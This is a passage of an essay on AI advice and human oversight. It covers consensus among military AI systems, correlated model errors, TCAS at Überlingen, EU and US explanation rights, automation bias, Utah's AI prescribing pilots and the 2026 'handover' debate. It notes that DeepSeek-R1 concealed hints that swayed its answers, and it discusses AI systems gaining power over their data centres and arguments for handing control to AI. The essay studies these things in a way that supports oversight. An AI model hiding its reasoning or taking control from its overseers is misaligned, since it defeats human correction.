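Hurricane forecasters could come to trust an AI model they did not understand because every storm let them check new forecasts. Armies fight major campaigns far less often, so a commander who receives a strange plan from an AI system has much less evidence for judging it. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) proposes that commanders stop relying on explanations and act when several independently developed AI systems reach the same answer. Andrew Hill is a professor at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command.

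### Why they give up on explanation

Hill and Blair open with Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant left his supply lines behind and marched his army between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look as wrong to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman.

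They argue that AI will find better strategies than people can, because it detects patterns in huge amounts of data and can learn by playing against itself. The more original a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand at first, since commanders judge plans by familiar principles and past battles. The system could offer an explanation, but in wartime nobody would have time to check that it matched the system's actual reasoning. They compare such explanations to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Commanders would have to either act on advice they don't understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who uses AI better.

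Their doubts about explanations are reasonable, because DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had changed its answers. Their expectation of superhuman strategy is a forecast based mainly on Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II. Gerras and Hill (2025) go further, arguing that military AI is poised to surpass even the most experienced commanders. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, is more sceptical, because successful commercial AI depends on institutional conditions that may not exist in war.

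The claim that original plans are hard to understand is weaker, and the Vicksburg example counts against it. Sherman understood Grant's plan but doubted it would work, because it put the army where the enemy would most like to have it. An AI's plan might also be easy to describe but hard to evaluate, and a commander could then raise specific objections and have staff investigate them.

### Two checks borrowed from artillery

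Artillery crews check their firing data by having people calculate it independently, and they fire only if the results match within a set tolerance. Hill and Blair call their version of this "calibration by consensus". Several AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, work on the same problem. If their answers are close enough, the recommendation goes to the commander.

The second check, "calibration by disagreement", is based on how gunners adjust their aim. They expect the first rounds to miss, see where the shells land and correct their aim until it is accurate enough to fire in earnest. Likewise, when AI systems disagree, people investigate why, since one system may be biased, for example, or have received bad data. Both checks run at machine speed, so people spend their time only on recommendations that pass and on disagreements that need investigating.

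Neither comparison fits campaign planning very well. A firing calculation has one right answer, but two good campaign plans may have little in common, so it is unclear what would count as a match. Comparing two crews' results catches mistakes in the calculation but not in the information both crews received, so if both start from the same wrong target location, their results will agree and both will miss the target.

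Staff officers comparing two AI plans can see that the plans differ, but not which is better or whether either is any good. They lack the feedback gunners use to adjust their aim, since gunners can see both the target and where the shell landed.

### What a shared flaw does to agreement

Suppose three systems each have to say whether an attack will succeed, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

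$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.001,$$

or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that a shared flaw, such as a false intelligence report, misleads all three in 5 percent of cases. For each system still to be wrong 10 percent of the time overall, it must also make its own independent errors in about 5.3 percent of the remaining cases. The chance that all three are wrong becomes

$$0.05+0.95\times 0.053^{3}\approx 0.050,$$

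or 5 percent, which is 50 times higher.

| | Independent errors | Shared flaw in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Systems disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

The systems with the shared flaw agree more often, but about 1 in 17 of their unanimous answers is wrong, instead of 1 in 730. A commander could easily take the extra agreement as a good sign. The second check does not help with the shared errors, because nobody has a reason to investigate when the systems agree.

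### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and putting the outputs to a vote. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases.

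Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99 percent of cases right. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. The published figures imply that if the failures had been independent, they would have coincided only about 126 times.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. If the same is true of AI systems, their agreement will be least informative in the hardest situations, where a commander most needs it.

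Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI and found the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs good enough to test. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs had drawn the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

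Voting still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, while groups of three that voted failed an average of 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three made together.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much voting among three AI-written programs improved reliability across 224 programming problems. Voting achieved only 43 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when the same model had written all three.

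Buying from different companies is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data, may build on the same underlying models and evaluate their products with the same tests. It recommends measuring independence directly, and again whenever a model changes.

### How often language models make the same mistake

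*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. A military that chose the three best models might therefore get answers that were less independent than it expected.

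Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. Predictions based on how often pairs of models failed together would have put this at only about 2.3 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, and the models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer. Still, the 5 percent in the example above is plausible.

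Chen also proves that comparing models two at a time cannot reveal how often they all fail together. Suppose three systems face four equally common situations. All three are wrong in the first, and in each of the other three a different system is the only one wrong. Each system is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as independence would predict. A military would have to test all three together to discover this.

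A test of legal knowledge shows why shared errors are dangerous and dissent is useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so a rule that required all 15 to agree would have let through a wrong answer on at most 1.6 percent of questions. Under that rule, however, a single weak model could block a correct answer, leaving people with many more disagreements to sort out.

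### Few wars and few original plans that systems agree on

The plans Hill and Blair most want to use may be the least likely to pass their first check, because systems that learned from the same military history may agree most readily on conventional plans. Suppose two systems recommend a conventional siege and a third recommends a march like Grant's. Because the systems disagree, human staff would then have to review all three plans, and by the article's argument they will struggle to judge the unusual one. The search for new chess ideas in AlphaZero also began where two strong versions of the program disagreed.

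Systems could still agree on an original plan. Instead of asking each system for its own plan, militaries could ask the other systems to attack a proposed plan in simulation. That might work better, because a system can recognize a good plan that it did not generate.

Hill and Blair also want trust to come from experience, but a useful track record takes many cases. Suppose a commander wants to be 95 percent confident that a system's plans fail less than a tenth of the time. Even if no plan ever failed, it would take 29 successes in a row, because a system that failed exactly a tenth of the time would have a chance of about

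$$0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$$

of succeeding that often. The 29 operations would also have to resemble the next one. As Brookings points out, military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data about them sparse.

Wargames can supply many more cases, but a simulation that misrepresents the enemy will mislead every system trained or tested in it. Real enemies also look for weaknesses, like those that researchers exploited to beat KataGo at Go. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of software that must almost never fail, and that engineers can't get around this by assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

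Hill and Blair's best reply is that commanders have to compare these checks with the alternatives. Without the checks, they argue, human overseers will either approve whatever the machines recommend or slow them down to human speed. Partial independence also helps. Even with the shared flaw in the example above, a unanimous answer is wrong 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one system alone.

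That is a good reason to consult several systems, but not to skip human review when they agree. Speed also matters most in decisions unlike Grant's. A missile defence crew may have seconds to act, while the staff planning a campaign may have days or weeks to look for an assumption common to all the systems.

### The rule that followed Überlingen

In aviation, a machine's instruction can already outrank a person's. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, and at about 35 seconds it tells them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

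On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two stations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and the collision alert on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call him, but could not get through. The most detailed account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU).

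| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
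| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people aboard |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and both aircraft kept descending.

Either the controller's instruction or TCAS could have prevented the collision on its own. The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted. It also says, in a passage quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The crews had two sources of advice and no common rule about which to follow first. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority, while crews trained in the United States already put TCAS first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

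Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would be too dangerous. Japan asked for the same change after a near-collision in 2001. MiGFlug reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, amended its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS priority over the controller.

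The BFU's reasoning resembles Hill and Blair's. It accepted that the pilot should make the final decision, but said the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". But the case for deferring to TCAS is much stronger than the case for commanders deferring to AI. TCAS handles one narrow problem, engineers can explain its logic to pilots in advance, and pilots can practise their response in a simulator. Obedience also makes the system safer, because each aircraft's manoeuvre depends on the other crew following its own TCAS instruction. In war, an enemy who knew that commanders had to obey their AI systems could try to exploit that.

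Armies can still learn from the accident to decide in advance whose instruction prevails. Hill and Blair do not say what should happen if a commander objects to a recommendation on which all the systems agree. Anyone writing doctrine based on their proposal would have to settle this before a crisis and specify when the commander may depart from the rule.

### What military policy requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems". It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to the department's summary, the weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the most recent.

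The directive is less restrictive than people often assume. An article in War on the Rocks points out that it bans no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that the relevant human judgement is the decision to authorise force before someone deploys the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping ambiguous phrases from the 2012 version, including the one about human judgement.

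The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it arguably does not cover an AI that only recommends plans. This omission matters more as planning software improves, and the Army War College expects systems such as the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control to become increasingly able to propose decisions. Allies have not settled the details either. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, finds three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners and offers draft procedures for units because official ones have yet to appear.

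None of this specifies how much a commander must understand to exercise "appropriate" judgement. Someone who approves a plan because three systems agree may have judged only the systems, not the plan.

### Too much hesitation or too little

Hill and Blair report that in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed their decisions by questioning the system's logic. Hill and Blair present this as a problem, but whether it was one depends on how good the recommendations were. Exercise organisers could test commanders' judgement by giving them a mixture of sound but unusual plans and plans with hidden flaws, then counting how often they reject the sound plans and approve the flawed ones.

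Commanders may also approve a machine's recommendations too readily. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (2026) describes how AI can greatly increase the number of potential targets while cutting the time for each decision from hours to minutes or seconds. People tend to trust machines even after a warning. In a Volvo experiment, almost 30 percent of participants let a semi-autonomous car hit an object. The column uses researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they could barely control.

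It also says that the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government arose partly over the distinction between fully autonomous weapons and those under human control. That distinction is little help in thinking about AI advisers, because commanders are formally in control whether they approve every recommendation within seconds or spend a day trying to find the flaw in a plan.

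## Legal rights to reasons, review and objection

Someone whom a machine has turned down for a loan or a job is in a weaker position than a commander who can refuse a machine's plan, because another party made the decision and may not want to explain it. The law gives that person a right to reasons and requires people to oversee some of the machines. These protections only work if the applicant can use the reasons and the overseers notice mistakes.

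### A ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading European judgment on what an explanation of an automated assessment must contain. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria, known in court as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy, and she tried to find out why.

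CK relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The people affected can usually contest such decisions and ask for a human to intervene, and they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phone operator had refused CK, while Dun & Bradstreet had only scored her. However, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that scoring can itself be an automated decision if the company using the score relies heavily on it.

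Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It told CK nothing new after that, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK sued again, and this time the court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score the company had disclosed to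 CK showed very good credit standing.

### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This means the explanation must be faithful, in the sense used for AI models. It must also be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company used. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated.

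Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because CK could not understand the decision from either. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the profiling that led to the refusal differed from the result it had given CK.

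CK may understand an explanation but still be unable to check it. A specialist could have used the expert's list to recalculate her score. With a short statement, she would have to trust the company, which had already given her information inconsistent with its own decision.

The Court's decision on trade secrets partly solves this problem. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. Officials can therefore examine a formula that CK never sees, but they need the expertise to do so and the will to enforce their findings. CK still had no adequate explanation more than five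 years after winning in 2019.

### An explanation the applicant could use

Suppose a company scores applicants with the formula

$$S = 50 + 3a + 2b - 20u$$

and accepts anyone who scores at least 60. Here $a$ is the number of years at the current address, $b$ the number of years with the same bank, and $u$ the number of unpaid bills on record. An applicant with two years at her address, seven years with her bank and one unpaid bill scores 50 + 6 + 14 − 20 = 50, so the company refuses her.

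It could write: "We calculated your score from address, banking and payment data, and it was below our minimum." Every word is true, but she can't tell whether any of the data are wrong. Sending her the formula alone would not help much either, since it doesn't reveal that the company thinks she left a bill unpaid. (This formula is at least short. A real one might have hundreds of inputs.)

A useful explanation would be: "You scored 50 and needed 60. We recorded two years at your address, seven years with your bank and an electricity bill unpaid since March. Without that bill you would have scored 70, and we would have accepted you." She could then reply that the bill belonged to the previous tenant, and if she proved it, the company would have no reason left to refuse her.

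The company could also truthfully tell her that she would have passed, with a score of 62, if she had lived at her address for six years. If it told her only that, she might wait four years when she could have disputed the bill the same afternoon. A statement of what would have changed the result can therefore mislead if the company chooses which change to mention.

Even the useful version doesn't explain why an unpaid bill lowers her score by 20 points. An applicant can correct a fact about herself, but someone has to compare many applicants' scores with how they later paid to find out whether the penalty is fair.

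### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule says that the reasons must be factors the scoring system actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

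The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose that in the invented scheme those people average 12 points for their address, 8 for their bank and −8 for unpaid bills. The applicant is 12 points behind them on unpaid bills and 6 behind on address, but 6 ahead on banking. The lender would list the unpaid bill first and her address second.

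She would get this notice without having to sue anyone, a great advantage over CK's position. But she might learn less from it. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, let alone how long would have been enough. The American rule is also limited to credit, while the GDPR covers other significant automated decisions, such as the rejection of a job application.

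### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

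Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions that significantly affect someone and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a person made the final decision based on the system's output, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

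Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the duty of human oversight will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists credit scoring among these systems. The duty will apply to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

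The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that would apply them. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

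It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is not in the part of the Act that the amendments postponed, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A company could argue that it does not have to explain any decisions under Article 86 until then.

### How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

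Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. People with this bias may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow its recommendation despite evidence that the recommendation is wrong.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, people who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people who had no aid and had to watch the instruments themselves.

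Experts are vulnerable to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
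| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists answered wrongly in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, and they departed from about 18 percent of the right suggestions. Experience helped a great deal with catching mistakes but hardly at all with recognising correct advice. If reviewers with the same error rates checked 100 answers from a system that got 95 of them right, they would correct about two of its five mistakes and change about 17 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Reviewers might well defer more to a system they knew was that accurate, but then they would probably catch fewer of its mistakes.

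*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found more encouraging results in a real workplace, a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had caused staff to see some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with information of their own, including what the caller had told them. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output cannot make that comparison.

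### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer misses an error, the organisation can hold them responsible, which puts them in what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". Elish argues that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest person. *Moral Crumple Zones* describes how operators took much of the blame for the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, although the design of the systems had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

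Companies may be creating such positions now. The Straits Times mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Whether this requirement is a safeguard or a way to assign blame depends largely on how many changes each senior engineer has to approve in a day.

### The case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that the policies depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments repeatedly find most people do poorly. The policies then do harm by making it acceptable to adopt systems too flawed to run on their own. An agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, it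 can blame that human.

An official who knows about automation bias could meet every formal requirement of Article 14 and still approve nearly everything, which is a serious objection to the article.

Others reply that organisations can design oversight better. Airlines train pilots in how their automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand at times to keep their skills, as The Straits Times points out. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that make people think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by having them decide first. These reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, though people liked them less. Airports measure how often each screener misses a weapon by using software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A benefits office could test its reviewers in the same way by planting wrong recommendations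 among real ones, provided it removed them before they affected anyone.

Green also wants a redesign, but one that starts earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. This rule is better than simply requiring a human reviewer. Planting errors for reviewers to catch is one way to gather the evidence, but it only works if someone knows which answers are wrong. A screener who misses a fake gun can see the mistake afterwards, but nobody could reliably plant subtle errors in the advice of a system that understands the problem better than its examiners do.

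### A review that loosens as the record grows

Utah is trying an arrangement in which human review shrinks as a system builds a record. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions from an AI system that examines scans of a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and other topical medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the review changes:

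| Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Prescriptions already sent, every week |
| All later ones | At least 10 percent of prescriptions, once a month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only once the physicians and the AI agree at least 95 percent of the time and the system has missed no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should prevent it from prescribing. Full review resumes after a critical failure or severe adverse event.

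Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its 12-month contract with Nolla, also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. This ban matters because every prescription carries a clinician's name, even though in the last stage that clinician may never have looked at it. An injured patient can pursue the company, but the clinician could still be blamed for an error they had little control over, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

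Doctors' objections have already changed how Utah runs these pilots. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned only afterwards of the state's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The state kept that pilot but dropped two drugs from it and raised the threshold for lighter review from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. The old threshold came to only slightly more than one prescription per drug, since the list had 192 drugs according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Nolla met the board before being approved, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

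Early results from Doctronic show that whether an AI system meets a state's threshold for agreement with physicians can depend on how the state counts agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the company's own physicians agreed with those recommendations 91 percent of the time. Human Progress reports that at least one of two physicians agreed in 97 percent of cases. Under a 95 percent threshold like Nolla's, the system would pass only if one physician's agreement were enough.

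Monthly samples are also weak at finding rare mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are dangerous. A 10 percent sample would include at least one of the five with a probability of about

$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41.$$

If the physician notices only half of the dangerous prescriptions in the sample, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 23 percent. That may be tolerable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but this kind of review would be a poor way to supervise a system that prescribes heart drugs.

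The pilot doesn't show that the AI treats acne better than a doctor, and its main test can't show that because it counts disagreements with the reviewers against the AI even when the AI is right. To loosen review for a superhuman system, Utah would have to score the results of treatment, much as the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against the storms. Nolla already checks in with patients every week and must send the state monthly reports that include any outcomes it has observed, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The state could compare those outcomes with those of dermatologists' patients who have similar acne.

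## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Utah decides when its prescribing AI has performed well enough for lighter review, and it can restore full review. In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued over whether humans should keep that kind of authority once machines make better decisions than they do. In *'Handoverism'. Who Decides?*, Parekh (2026) describes "handoverism" as the view that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI.

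The heads of the two companies at the centre of the dispute both reject the idea of surrendering human control to AI. Early in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Later that month Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest he believed in surrendering "human free will" to AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes both the report and his reply.

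Some people expect a handover to AI without wanting one. In his lecture *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, says that many in the industry think handover is inevitable or cannot picture an alternative that would survive superintelligent machines. He despises this resignation. The blogger Scott Alexander openly defends handover in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh, Alexander's scenarios range from an AI that wins a presidential election to a godlike one that arranges the world as it sees fit.

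### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes two things that are both called "handover". People hand over trust when they rely on AI systems that could do them great harm and that they could not stop. They hand over decisions when the AI's recommendations determine what happens, even if a human still signs off on them. The draft compares the second case to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war.

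The group expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. For example, AI systems might control their own data centres, and so be able to seize power, while officials still insisted on approving choices the AI would make better. The group says it isn't confident about this.

A reader of the draft objected that the idea of handing over trust is vague. A company's employees, acting together, could also destroy the company, but nobody would normally say the shareholders had handed over trust. The reader would instead ask how much oversight and how many checks remain. That is easier to investigate than whether a handover has "happened", and the answer differs for each kind of decision.

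### Better decisions and the pressure of competition

One argument for handing decisions to AI is that human decisions can leave people worse off. If an AI treats patients more successfully than doctors do, a hospital that lets doctors overrule it may provide worse care. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) pointed out that keeping a human in the loop assumes humans decide better, which isn't always true. Human leaders also break promises. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States and China might one day rely on suitably trained AI systems to enforce a treaty that neither would trust the other's leaders to keep.

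Competition could bring about a handover even if nobody favoured one. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than rival firms whose people work with AI. Its human managers only slow it down, so its owners have a strong reason to remove them. Other companies then have to do the same or fail. Each decision to delegate makes sense on its own, so people could lose power without any AI rebelling or any owner wanting that outcome. Paul Christiano argued similarly in 2014, in a passage AI Impacts quotes, that humans would find it increasingly hard to control events once machines did nearly all productive work, including management.

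This is a serious argument, but the law affects the outcome. If every company in a country had to keep directors who could overrule its AI systems and who answered for the results, no company there could gain an advantage by dismissing them. Such a law would do much less to limit the pressure from foreign competitors, and least to limit the pressure between rival armies.

### Whether people improve on a better machine

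Ball's company gains by removing its managers only if the managers add nothing. Experiments can test this. The meta-analysis King cites, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would be at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo results.

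That average includes some gains. When people were better than the AI, they did better with it than alone. Combinations of people and AI also did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, than on decisions. The experiments predate the superhuman systems of 2026, but the losses came where the AI was better than people. That is a reason to expect more losses with stronger systems, unless people also get better at using the AI.

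Newer evidence is mostly consistent with this. In 2025, the AI model that US hurricane forecasters consulted predicted Atlantic storm tracks more accurately than they did at most lead times. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated chess teams, a much weaker partner did not improve the team's play.

People may still have something to add, but they may do more good by deciding in advance how much weight to give each source, as Alet and colleagues did for storm forecasts, than by stepping in case by case.

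### When overruling helps

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and a reviewer can reverse any answer. Each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one, so if all mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer helps only if more than half of the answers they reverse were wrong.

That is a demanding standard when the machine is good, because it gives so few wrong answers to find. Let $a$ be the share of answers the machine gets right, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer reverses, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer reverses. The reviewer improves the results if

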